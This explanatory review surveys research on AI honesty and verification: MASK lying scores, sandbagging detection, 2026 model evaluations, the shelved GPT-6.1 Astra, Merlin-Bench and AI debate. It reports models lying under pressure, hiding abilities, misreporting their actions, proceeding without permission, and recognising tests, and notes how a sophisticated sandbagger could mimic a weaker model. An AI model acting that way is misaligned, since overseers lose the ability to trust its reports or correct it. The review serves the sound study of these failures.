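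The small Llama model lied least of the models tested, so it has the best honesty score, 86.9 per cent. But it gave an explicitly honest answer on fewer than one item in seven. On most of the others, it either evaded the question or had no consistent belief to contradict.

Ren and colleagues checked whether missing beliefs explained the negative correlation between computing power and honesty. When they left out the items on which a model had no belief, the correlation weakened but stayed negative. They also ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a model as lying if it lied even once. With this stricter measure and the same items left out, they found no correlation. Neither check removes the advantage of a model that already believes the falsehood. The results are good evidence that extra computing power did not make these models honest, but weaker evidence that it made them dishonest.

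The repeated runs also showed that a single run can understate how often a model lies. GPT-4o lied on 44.5 per cent of the items in one run, but on 63.0 per cent at least once in ten runs. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figure rose from 26.6 to 42.1 per cent. An editor who reruns a prover until she likes its answer is therefore likely to get more lies than the single-run rates would lead her to expect.

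Ren and colleagues attribute high honesty scores mainly to developers' choices in design and training. Adding an instruction to be honest raised the score of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 by 12.2 per cent and that of the 13-billion version by 8.8 per cent. Training the models to make their internal activity resemble the activity that follows such an instruction raised their scores by 6.6 and 13.1 per cent respectively, but neither method eliminated lying.

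### When is an answer a belief?

MASK can detect a lie only if the neutral answer shows what the model believes. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that people disagree about whether language models have beliefs, and adopt a working definition in which a model's belief is the answer it gives when it is under no pressure to deceive, provided its answers to related questions agree. For example, a model that believes Paris is the capital of France should also direct a traveller to Paris when asked the way to the capital.

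Ren and colleagues offer some evidence that this definition captures something real. Larger models passed the consistency checks more often, as one would expect if they held more stable information about the world. The researchers also asked GPT-4o whether its earlier replies were true, using a follow-up question meant to remove the pressure. When MASK had labelled a reply clearly honest or clearly dishonest, GPT-4o's own account agreed with the label 83.6 per cent of the time. But both methods rely on what the model says when it is not under pressure, so a model that misreports its beliefs even then could pass both.

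If the neutral answers conflict, the model has no belief under this definition, but the conflict doesn't show why the answers differ. The model may be guessing, confused by a change of wording, or deliberately altering its answer. Chern and colleagues treat inconsistency as one aspect of dishonesty in their 2024 benchmark, BEHONEST, but state that their results cannot separate intentional dishonesty from inability. They suggest that some of the inconsistency may come from the way language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

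Chern and colleagues also use a different standard for knowledge. They count a model as knowing a fact if it can answer correctly over repeated attempts, so a firmly held mistake does not count as knowledge. Such mistakes have to count as beliefs in MASK, because otherwise the benchmark could not identify a model that is sincere but wrong.

Lack of ability can also look like honesty. In one of Chern and colleagues' tests, models played Werewolf, a party game in which the werewolves have to hide their identity. GPT-4o hid its identity in 96.9 per cent of its replies, but the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 did so in only 6.8 per cent, often giving itself away with phrases such as "as one of werewolves". In another test, models had to mislead a burglar. In some replies that counted as non-deceptive, Llama 2 announced that it was laying a false trail. Chern and colleagues attributed these results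 to poor reasoning rather than honesty.

### Telling "cannot" from "will not"

MASK would label a model inaccurate if it gave the same wrong answer to every neutral question, even if it knew the right one. Deliberately hiding an ability in this way is called sandbagging, and it can mislead anyone who uses tests to decide what a model can do. If every available model pretended to miss errors like the one in line 412, the editor would conclude that current AI could not detect the flaw. Under the negligent falsehood standard proposed by Evans and colleagues, she would then excuse a prover that called the proof valid.

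*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which leading models underperformed on selected tests when told to, and others in which some models did so without being told. It adopts a method that neuropsychologists use to detect people who exaggerate memory loss. On a test with fixed options, someone who really can't remember scores at about chance, so someone who scores well below chance must know the right answers and be avoiding them.

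The editor could adapt this test by showing her prover 20 pairs of lines, one sound and one faulty, and asking it to pick the faulty line in each pair. A prover that can't tell them apart should pick about ten correctly. By guessing, it would get three or fewer right in about one of every 780 runs of the test, and none right in fewer than one in a million. If the prover picked the sound line every time, she could therefore be almost certain that it could tell the lines apart.

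But a sandbagging model can ignore the questions instead of avoiding the right answers. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, small models told to underperform tended to favour certain answer positions rather than steer away from correct options. If the correct answers are spread evenly, a model that always picks the same position scores at chance, just like one that knows nothing. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) then shuffled the options and found that the preference followed position, not content. An unusual pattern of answers can therefore reveal a crude sandbagger, but the paper warns that a sophisticated one could imitate both the score and the answer pattern of a weaker model.

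*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested methods a team of auditors could use to distinguish benign models from models prepared to hide their abilities. The auditors failed when they relied only on the models' replies, because the sandbagging models imitated a weaker model. Prompts designed to bring out full performance did not work reliably either. Training worked much better, and a single correct demonstration of the task was enough to restore the sandbagging models' full performance.

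One example cannot teach a model much mathematics, so if the editor trained her prover on one correctly marked proof and it then found the flaw in line 412, she could infer that it already had most of the necessary ability. She still would not know whether it had been hiding that ability. In the auditing game, training sometimes improved the benign models too, perhaps because the demonstration made the task clearer. The paper therefore recommends this kind of training for removing possible sandbagging, but warns that using it to identify sandbaggers leads to false accusations. If training did not improve the prover, that would be some evidence that it could not find the flaw, though a model that learned to sandbag by itself might respond differently from the models in the game.

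Auditors can also look inside a model by reading its written reasoning or by training a probe, a small program that looks for signs of deception in the model's internal activity. These methods might reveal intention more directly than a test score. However, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that probes perform differently from model to model and struggle to recognise kinds of deception they were not trained on. No method in these studies reliably distinguishes a model that will not answer from one that cannot, so changing the conditions and seeing whether the ability appears gives better evidence.

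### Honesty scores in 2026

Recent Anthropic models lie much less on MASK than the models of early 2025 did. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party guide to Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model an honesty rate of 95.4 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.3 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.1 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.4 per cent in the original study, but that study included the private items, so the comparison is only approximate. The newer models' rates also don't separate honest answers from evasions.

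Honesty has not risen with every release. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 before its release in July, and the model's *System Card* (2026) reports that it lied slightly more often on 904 public MASK items than Mythos Preview and Claude Sonnet 5 did. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, calls it the company's most capable model but reports that it was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. When system prompts asked it to assert claims it knew to be false, it complied more often if it judged the harm to be low.

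Accuracy needs its own test. Anthropic found that when Opus 5 answered factual questions without looking anything up, its accuracy was 11 per cent higher than that of Claude Opus 4.8, but its rate of false answers was also 6 per cent higher. Both can rise when a model attempts more questions. Anthropic also found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. MASK would not detect this fault, because it compares answers and not degrees of confidence. The fault would matter in prover-estimator debate, where Bob's task is to state accurate probabilities.

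The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, took a different approach to sincerity in its independent tests of Opus 5. It gave models the beginning of a transcript in which the model was already sabotaging safety research, let them continue, and compared their written reasoning with their actions. The reasoning did not match the actions in 1.6 per cent of cases for Opus 5 and 15.6 per cent for Claude Mythos 5. This method can expose a discrepancy without asking the model what it believes, provided that the written reasoning reflects the model's actual reasoning. That condition is becoming harder to rely on. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning.

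A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. When the Institute's testers asked Opus 5 to tell real transcripts from synthetic copies, it was right 95 per cent of the time. They warned that good results might therefore not carry over to ordinary use. The same doubt applies to MASK, since a model that recognises a pressure prompt may answer honestly only because it expects someone to check. Anthropic's monitoring found no sandbagging in either Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1, but it could miss a model that hid its abilities well.

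### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's account, reports that the model was better than the company's earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it did worse than its predecessor in tests of whether a model does what people want. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story, says the model showed more deception, at times failing to disclose accurately what it had or had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

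This is further evidence that a developer can't infer honesty from ability, although it is less precise than a MASK score. An agent may misreport its actions because it is lying or because it has lost track of a long task, and the news accounts don't show which happened. Jain also said the model had improved in what OpenAI calls laziness, so it put in more effort but reported its work less reliably. An editor using such a prover might get a more thorough search of the 600 lines, but she couldn't rely on its report of which lines it had checked.

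## How well do current models defend true claims to a strict verifier?

*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces Merlin-Bench, which measures how well language models can get true claims accepted, something MASK does not test. The benchmark has 100 cases from 15 families of problems. In each case, one program generates a true claim, and the model has to convince a second program, the verifier, under a fixed protocol.

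Because every claim is true, the models have no reason to lie, and their scores measure completeness rather than honesty. The scores also don't show whether a model can tell true claims from false ones. Shu and colleagues describe a version that would test this by opening one session for a claim and another for its negation, and giving credit only if the verifier accepted exactly one. They have not used it for any published score.

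When a model fails to defend a true claim, the verifier is very unlikely to be the cause. In five of the six families with several rounds, the verifier always accepts a prover that follows the protocol correctly. In the sixth, it wrongly rejects such a prover less than once in ten billion attempts. In all six, it accepts a false claim less than once in eight million attempts.

### The cases and the scores

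The cases fall into three tiers.

- **One message (36 cases).** The model finds a certificate and sends it. For example, it sends the largest possible flow through a network, together with a bottleneck which shows that no larger flow exists.
- **Several rounds (40 cases).** The model answers random challenges, as in sum-check or the coin game for two graphs.
- **Practical verifiers (24 cases).** The model writes a proof for Lean, which checks mathematics, or Dafny, which checks programs, or it submits a proof in the DRAT format that nothing satisfies a formula.

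The model has 600 seconds for each case, starting when the verifier starts. Reading the task, writing code and waiting for the verifier's final check all count toward this limit. The model gets one attempt per case, and a rejection or a timeout ends it.

Shu and colleagues designed the instances to be hard in general but manageable for a prover that spots a hidden structure. They kept a case only if GPT-5.6 Sol could finish it in time when given the structure and a reference solution, and if at least one weaker model failed without this help. The scores are therefore useful for comparing models, but they don't measure how often a model could prove a claim from ordinary work. The selection may also have favoured Sol slightly, since it removed every case that Sol could not finish even with this help.

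They ran GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra three times each, and the table gives their averages. The other scores come from single runs.

| Model | One message (36) | Several rounds (40) | Practical verifiers (24) | Total (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25.0 | 21.0 | 16.0 | 62.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 | 18 | 17 | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 21 | 13 | 19 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 19.7 | 9.3 | 12.3 | 41.3 |
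| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 16 | 12 | 8 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 16 | 10 | 9 | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 19 | 9 | 7 | 35 |
| GLM 5.3 | 17 | 9 | 6 | 32 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 18 | 8 | 5 | 31 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 | 3 | 3 | 22 |

Most of the models had similar scores on the one-message cases, but their scores differed much more on cases that required a longer exchange. Luna and Kimi K3 both passed 16 one-message cases, but Luna passed 10 of the longer ones and Kimi K3 only 3. Models that did well on the first two tiers also tended to do well with the practical verifiers (rank correlation 0.834).

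### A case with 384 rounds

One of the sum-check cases has 384 yes-or-no variables and 768 small tables. Each table gives a number for every setting of two of the variables. The weight of a full assignment is the product of the 768 numbers it selects. The prover has to state the sum of the weights over all 2^384 assignments, modulo a large prime, and then defend that total.

There are too many weights to add one by one. But the generator built every table by multiplying a number for one variable by a number for the other, which the task description doesn't mention. A prover that notices this can group the numbers by variable and rewrite the sum as a product of 384 small sums.

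Finding the total is only the first step, as a version with two variables shows. Suppose the first variable contributes 2 for no and 5 for yes, and the second contributes 1 for no and 4 for yes. The total is (2 + 5) × (1 + 4), or 35.

1. The prover claims 35 and sends the polynomial 10 + 15t. Its values at t = 0 and t = 1 are 10 and 25, which add up to 35.
2. The verifier picks a random number, say 3. The polynomial equals 55 there, so the prover now has to defend 55.
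3. The prover sets the first variable to 3. The straight line through 2 (at 0) and 5 (at 1) reaches 11 at 3, so the prover sends 11 × (1 + 3t). The values at 0 and 1 are 11 and 44, which add up to 55.

To get 11, the prover multiplies the number for no by 1 − 3 and the number for yes by 3, so that 2 × (−2) + 5 × 3 = 11. In their advice for this family, Shu and colleagues warn against using −3 in place of 1 − 3. A prover that makes this mistake gets 9 and sends 9 × (1 + 3t). The values at 0 and 1 are then 9 and 36, which add up to 45. The sum should be 55, so the verifier rejects the claim, although 35 was the right total.

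In the full case, the prover has to give 384 such replies correctly and in order, each depending on the random numbers it has received so far. Ten minutes allows about a second and a half per round, even if the prover spends no time reading the task or finding the structure.

### The wrong method, or the right method badly carried out

Shu and colleagues examined one run each of Sol and Terra to see how the models lost multi-round cases. They first checked whether the model had found an adequate method.

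| Outcome in 40 multi-round cases | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepted | 24 | 9 |
| Right method, but the run failed | 8 | 7 |
| No adequate method | 8 | 24 |

Sol won 24 of the 32 cases in which it had the right method, and Terra won 9 of 16, so even a model that knows how to play the honest prover often fails to do so all the way to the end.

Separately, they counted practical errors, such as sending a malformed message, losing track of the exchange or breaking a rule about files. Sol made them in 7 of its 16 losing runs and Terra in 18 of its 31. Terra had the right method in only 7 losing runs, so at least 11 of its 18 runs with practical errors also lacked the right method and would have lost even without those errors.

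The time limit may also have mattered. Sol averaged about 269 seconds when it won and 532 seconds when it lost, and many of its losing runs used the full ten minutes. Some of those runs might have succeeded with a longer limit, but the experiment didn't test one.

### Tools and advice

The models relied heavily on being able to write and run programs. When Shu and colleagues took away all tools on 18 one-message cases, Terra's passes fell from 10 to 2 and Sol's from 12 to 2. The software that connects a model to its tools matters too. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 12 multi-round cases with DeepSeek's own software but 7 with OpenAI's Codex.

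A program is especially valuable in a long exchange. If a prover works out each reply separately, even rare mistakes add up over 384 rounds, but a correct program gets every reply right.

Shu and colleagues also tested whether three kinds of advice would help Terra on the 40 multi-round cases. Without advice, it passed 9.

- **Advice on carrying out the exchange**, such as saving every reply and leaving time for the last message, raised this to 14.
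- **A general method for the family of problems** left it at 9. Terra lacked an adequate method in 18 cases instead of 24, but the number of cases it lost despite having the right method rose from 7 to 13.
- **An explanation of how the particular case was built**, with a strategy for solving it and the general method, raised it to 22.

Terra's multi-round score hardly changed over three ordinary runs, so the gain of five from practical advice is probably not chance. More surprisingly, six more runs had the right method, but the total number of wins did not rise. Even with the most detailed advice, Terra lost 18 cases in which the claim was true and it had been told the structure.

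Models can also learn from one another's attempts. Shu and colleagues had Sol write a short study guide based on records of the first two tiers. On a doubled set of 48 cases with practical verifiers, Terra passed 51 per cent after reading Sol's guide and 36 per cent after reading one that Terra had written without seeing any records. Sol's score rose from 65 to 73 per cent with its own guide, but that gain is smaller than the variation between its runs.

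### Training models to convince a verifier

The models in Merlin-Bench were not specially trained for its protocols. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues proposed this kind of training in 2024. Their self-proving models learn to answer a question and then convince a fixed, hand-written verifier that this particular answer is correct. Training can use the verifier's verdict as the reward.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) explain in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that soundness for a self-proving model has to hold against every prover, but the model's ability to convince the verifier is an average over inputs. Suppose a model convinces the verifier on 95 per cent of inputs. If the verifier accepts an answer, the user can rely on it, but the user can't know from the average whether the model can prove its answer to a particular question. The model might fail every time on one kind of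 question that makes up the remaining 5 per cent, which completeness in the usual sense would rule out.

An older approach trains the verifier as well. In the prover-verifier games that Anil and colleagues introduced in 2021, a prover sends one message, and a verifier learns to give the right verdict. Kirchner and colleagues applied the idea to language models in 2024. They trained two provers to convince the verifier, a "helpful" one with correct solutions and a "sneaky" one with wrong solutions.

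Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, report that the helpful prover became more accurate during this training and the verifier became harder to fool. People with little time also found the solutions easier to check. However, the prover was somewhat less accurate than a model trained only to answer correctly.

Hammond and Adam-Day also showed that, for at least one problem that has a valid proof system, reaching equilibrium in the one-message game is neither necessary nor sufficient for validity. Training could therefore reach equilibrium and still produce a verifier that gives no guarantee. A single message also limits the game to problems in NP, whereas a protocol with many rounds can in theory cover PSPACE.

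They distinguish two aims for training a verifier to check code. One is for the verifier to be right on average, which leaves room for a prover to fool it with particular pieces of bad code. The other is for it to be hard to fool on any code, which is closer to soundness. Under either aim, their definition of the game assumes that every prover could find the right answer if the decision were left to it.

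### When the verifier is another model

For many questions, nobody can write a program that checks the answer. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) uses a second language model as the verifier instead. The prover picks an answer to a multiple-choice question and supports it with three to five smaller claims. The verifier accepts, rejects or challenges the claim it finds most doubtful, and the prover replies. The system reports an answer with high confidence only if the verifier accepts it and the prover has never changed it.

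Sedoc and colleagues tried this on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set covering many subjects. They report how many answers each verifier accepted and how many of those were right. From these figures we can calculate how often each verifier accepted right and wrong answers.

| Prover and verifier | Questions | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
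|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini | GPQA Diamond | 54% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite | GPQA Diamond | 59% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 84% | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 67% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | Humanity's Last Exam | 69% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 23% | 33% |

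GPT-5.4 mini accepted very few wrong answers, but it also rejected almost half of the right ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku 4.5 was more likely to accept a wrong answer than a right one: 15.2 per cent of the answers it accepted were correct, compared with 22.3 per cent of the rest.

Sedoc and colleagues interpret the scores to mean that Haiku challenged claims it vaguely recognised and accepted those it could not evaluate. This fits the better results of stronger pairs. Even GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same trouble in engineering, where 5 of the 16 accepted answers were right, compared with 5 of the 9 that were not accepted. With only 25 questions, this difference could be due to chance.

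A stricter verifier accepts fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. When Sedoc and colleagues required Haiku to make at least one challenge before accepting, it accepted about 33 per cent of wrong GPQA answers, down from 52 per cent, and 73 per cent of right ones, down from 84 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues prove a general result for a human verifier about the trade-off in adding checks, which protect better against false claims but give an honest prover more chances to lose. If the prover gives an adequate reply 99 per cent of the time and the person checks it correctly 99 per cent of the time, the guaranteed chance that a true claim survives is about 90 per cent after five rounds but only 67 per cent after twenty. A false claim that passes each check at most half the time survives five rounds at most once in 32 attempts and twenty rounds less than once in a million.

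These experiments also assume that the prover defends its best answer. In two further tests, Zhang and colleagues told the prover to defend a wrong answer, and the verifier rejected most of these attempts. Sedoc and colleagues warn that a prover could still defeat the method by adapting its argument to the verifier's weaknesses.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Mathematics has strict verifiers in proof checkers such as Lean, but models can produce results faster than people run them through these checkers. In September 2026, OpenAI released a manuscript on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, with a Lean version of the proof. In October, it published 722 manuscripts written by the same unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many, but not all, have Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, according to The Next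 Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

A manuscript without a Lean proof leaves a mathematician in the same position as the journal editor with her 600 lines. The result may be correct and new, but someone has to read the argument to know. The release doesn't measure how well the model defends its claims, because a missing Lean proof could mean that the model failed to write one or that nobody asked it to. Even when Lean accepts a proof, a person has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the manuscript.

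## Does the debater with the true answer win when it is the weaker one?

When a reliable verifier such as Lean checks the proof, a prover with a true claim can fail only through its own shortcomings. In a debate, it can also lose because its opponent argues better. A debater may have an advantage because it is more skilled, or because it is defending the true answer and that is easier. If the weaker debater has the true answer, the two advantages are on opposite sides.

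*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) separates a model's debating skill from the advantage of having the correct answer by giving each model two ratings, one for defending correct answers and one for defending wrong ones. The ratings use the Elo scale from chess, on which a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning. Suppose a strong model is rated 130 with the correct answer and 70 with a wrong one, and a weak model is rated 30 and −30. Having the correct answer is then worth 60 points to either model, while the strong model's greater skill is worth 100.

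| Debater with the correct answer | Opponent | Chance that the correct answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Strong (130) | Weak (−30) | 72% |
| Strong (130) | Strong (70) | 59% |
| Weak (30) | Weak (−30) | 59% |
| Weak (30) | Strong (70) | 44% |

In this invented case, the correct answer has an advantage, but the weak model still loses most of the debates in which it is right. An experimenter who had the two models swap sides and averaged the results would report that the correct answer won 58 per cent of the time. That is almost the same as for equally strong models, so the average would not show how often the weak model loses when it is right.

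### Assigned sides and chosen sides

Most experimenters assign the sides. They take a question whose answer they know, tell one debater to defend that answer and the other to defend a wrong one, and call the first the honest debater. Its answer to the main question is true because the experimenters picked it. Its side is not evidence of whether it is sincere, since it would have defended the wrong answer if they had told it to.

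A debater labelled "honest" for having the correct answer may still make false statements in defending it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used human debaters, and at least one who had the correct answer decided that lying was the best way to defend it. In 8 per cent of the debates that the judges got wrong, the "honest" debater was found to have said something false.

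Assigning sides can also make the truth look easier to defend than it is. Khan and colleagues found that models often conceded when they had to argue for a wrong answer. To reduce this, the researchers had to adjust their prompts and choose plausible wrong answers. Developers had trained these models to be honest, which may have made them worse at defending false answers. A model willing to deceive might not have this disadvantage.

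A model can instead defend the answer it prefers. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, studied this by selecting debates in which a model's assigned answer matched the one it gave when asked directly. The model's own answer was correct on 88 per cent of questions about an article, 84 per cent of other text questions and 71 per cent of questions with images. Even a sincere debater that picks its own side will therefore sometimes defend a wrong answer.

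Without an opponent, such a model convinced the judge about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. When the model had an opponent, the judge was much better at noticing wrong answers but accepted somewhat fewer right ones.

Letting a model choose its side does not guarantee sincerity either. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, recorded the opinions of four models, then asked each to choose a side to defend. When they described a judge likely to disagree with the model, it often chose the judge's side over its own. When they left out the description, the models rarely switched. If a model is trying to win, its choice may show what it expects the judge to accept rather than what it believes.

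### Early experiments with equal debaters

Michael and colleagues recruited most of their debaters from New York University's debate team. The judges had to answer hard questions about a science-fiction story they could not read. The debaters had read the story and could show the judges short, verified quotations. For comparison, the experimenters used consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for the correct answer half the time and for a wrong one the other half.

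Judges were right in 84 per cent of the human debates and 74 per cent of the human consultancies, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. With GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and advisers, the figures were 78 and 80 per cent, so debate gave no advantage. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87 per cent of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74 per cent when it argued for the right one. Human advisers with the wrong answer deceived the judge 40 per cent of the time.

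Khan and colleagues used similar questions but replaced the human debaters with language models. They made the models more persuasive by having them write several versions of each argument and letting another model pick the most convincing. The judge's accuracy rose as the debaters became more persuasive, but fell when single advisers became more persuasive. A more persuasive adviser can more easily convince the judge of a wrong answer, whereas in these debates the opponent improved too, because both sides were copies of the same model. The result therefore doesn't show what happens when only the debater arguing for the wrong answer improves.

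The verified quotations also helped the debater with the true answer. When the debaters could argue but not quote, accuracy fell, because a debater with the wrong answer could more easily invent a version of the story that supported it.

Kenton and colleagues extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions with images. Copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro debated before judges that were mostly weaker. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every kind of task. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, it did little or no better after a debate than answering alone. The benefit of the earlier debates may have come largely from showing the judge hidden evidence.

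### Judges who already have an opinion

In the story experiments, judges started with almost no view of the answer. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people who already held mainstream or sceptical views of COVID-19 and asked them to judge factual claims about it. Two GPT-4o debaters with access to reference sources argued for opposite verdicts. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent across 448 debates, and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent across the same number of consultancies.

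GPT-4o argued for both true and false answers in the consultancies, so they give a rough measure of how much having the true answer helps. Judges who began with the wrong verdict switched to the right one in 75 per cent of the 83 sessions where GPT-4o argued for it, while judges who began with the right verdict switched to the wrong one in 51 per cent of the 140 sessions where GPT-4o argued for that.

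Among people with mainstream views, accuracy fell from 63 to 56 per cent after consultancy with a single adviser and rose from 64 to 71 per cent after debate. Sceptics became more accurate under both methods, and the difference between the methods for them was small enough to be due to chance.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic. Debate raised human accuracy from 41 to 58 per cent, which is still not far above guessing, and consultancy did not help.

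The table gives judge accuracy in per cent for four of these experiments with equal debaters. For the two most recent, it includes only human judges. Where the third column has two figures, the first is for judges who then saw a debate and the second is for judges who then questioned an adviser.

| Debaters | Judges | Before any help | After debate | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | About 50 | 84 | 74 |
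| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | About 50 | 78 | 80 |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | GPT-4-Turbo without the story | 48 | 76 | 54 |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 60 | 88 | 78 |
| GPT-4o (Rahman and colleagues) | People | 63 / 61 | 70 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Carro and colleagues, 2026) | People | 41 / 51 | 58 | 49 |

Model judges had mixed results in the 2026 experiment. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 per cent, although that fall could be chance. Both started with far more correct answers than the human judges, so they had less room to improve.

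### A critic that may agree

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) did not assign sides. A model writes a solution to a programming or logic problem and argues for it. The same model, acting as a critic, then agrees or disagrees with the solution, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. Because the critic can agree, it doesn't have to attack a solution it finds correct.

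The baseline for debate was a single adviser defending its own solution. The score gave equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. With the main prompts, debate scored 14 to 16 points higher than the baseline in three of five pairings of debater and judge, and made no clear difference in the other two.

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was only about as good as the judge, and the judge checked fewer claims after the critic had spoken, tending to treat the critic's disagreement itself as evidence. With only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues can't fully separate the effects of these conditions from those of general differences in ability.

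Letting the two sides answer each other made no measurable difference. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening verdict, so the critic helped mainly by finding the error. If the journal editor hired a critic no better than she was at spotting faulty lines, the critic's sincerity would do little to help her, even against an author of modest skill.

### Arguing for and against a belief

Carro and colleagues (2025) asked the models each question five times and took each model's most common answer as its belief. They dropped every question on which any model changed its answer after a rewording, which left 145 of 300. Most were moral dilemmas, and none had an agreed answer. OpenAI's o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash then debated one another on both sides of each question, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge.

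All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. Carro and colleagues (2025) take this as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge's opinions could explain part of the result. In debates where both sides spoke at once, the judge, Haiku, favoured the same side of a given question 84.5 per cent of the time on average, even though the debaters changed. If Haiku shared most of the debaters' opinions, they would have won more often when arguing for their own beliefs simply because the judge already agreed.

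The quality of the arguments also counts against a simple explanation. GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments by the same model, one for that model's belief and one against it, without being told which was which. It tended to rate the argument against the belief as clearer and more relevant. The models could apparently write good arguments for views they rejected.

Skill mattered a great deal in these debates. The strongest model, o3, won more than 70 per cent of its debates, even though every pair of models swapped sides. But the questions had no correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether a weaker model would have done better arguing for a true one.

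### When one debater is stronger

For questions with correct answers, the best evidence on unequal debaters comes from tournaments. Khan and colleagues entered 20 debaters, built from four language models with different amounts of help in choosing arguments, and never matched a debater against itself. Every model was more persuasive when arguing for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive debaters. However, the best predictor of a debater's persuasiveness was the underlying model. Having the correct answer and being a stronger model both help, but the overall trend does not show which matters more when a weak model argues for the correct answer against a strong one.

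Kenton and colleagues paired five debaters of different strengths and had them make only opening arguments. All five did better when arguing for the correct answer, but this advantage did not clearly grow with skill when the judge had the same information as the debaters. We therefore can't assume that the truth becomes easier to defend as models improve.

Even when the debaters are equally able, the one with the true answer often loses because it argues poorly. Khan and colleagues found that when human judges got a debate wrong, the most common cause was weak arguments from the debater with the correct answer, usually because it had chosen poor quotations. Michael and colleagues found that in 46 per cent of the mistaken judgements in human debates, the debater with the correct answer had failed to use important evidence. A stronger opponent would presumably exploit such failures more often.

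Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied a different gap, between the debaters and the judge. They rated models separately as judges and as debaters and compared these ratings with the models' general ability. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers, more capable models were better judges but hardly better at defeating the judge as debaters. On another set of questions, neither rating changed much with ability.

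Engels and colleagues used the fitted ratings to estimate that oversight by debate would succeed 51.7 per cent of the time if the overseen system was 400 points ahead of the trusted judge in general ability. Their estimates for three other oversight games were between 9 and 14 per cent. A judge who guesses between two answers is right half the time, so debate starts from a higher base than a game in which the overseer must catch a hidden attack. The debate estimate assumes that the two debaters really oppose each other, and it does not show how often a weak truthful debater would beat a strong liar.

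Kraak, Lupi and Wilkes tested that case directly in a small experiment, which they described on the Effective Altruism Forum. A Llama 3 model with 405 billion parameters defended computer programs, some of which contained a deliberately hidden flaw. A version with 8 billion parameters argued that each program was unsafe, and another copy of the smaller model judged. Of the 300 programs, 73 ran, and 34 of those had the flaw.

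The small model won 14 of the 34 debates in which it was right (41 per cent) and 14 of the 39 in which it was wrong (36 per cent). The large model won about six debates in ten whether it was right or wrong. With so few cases, the five-point difference could easily be due to chance.

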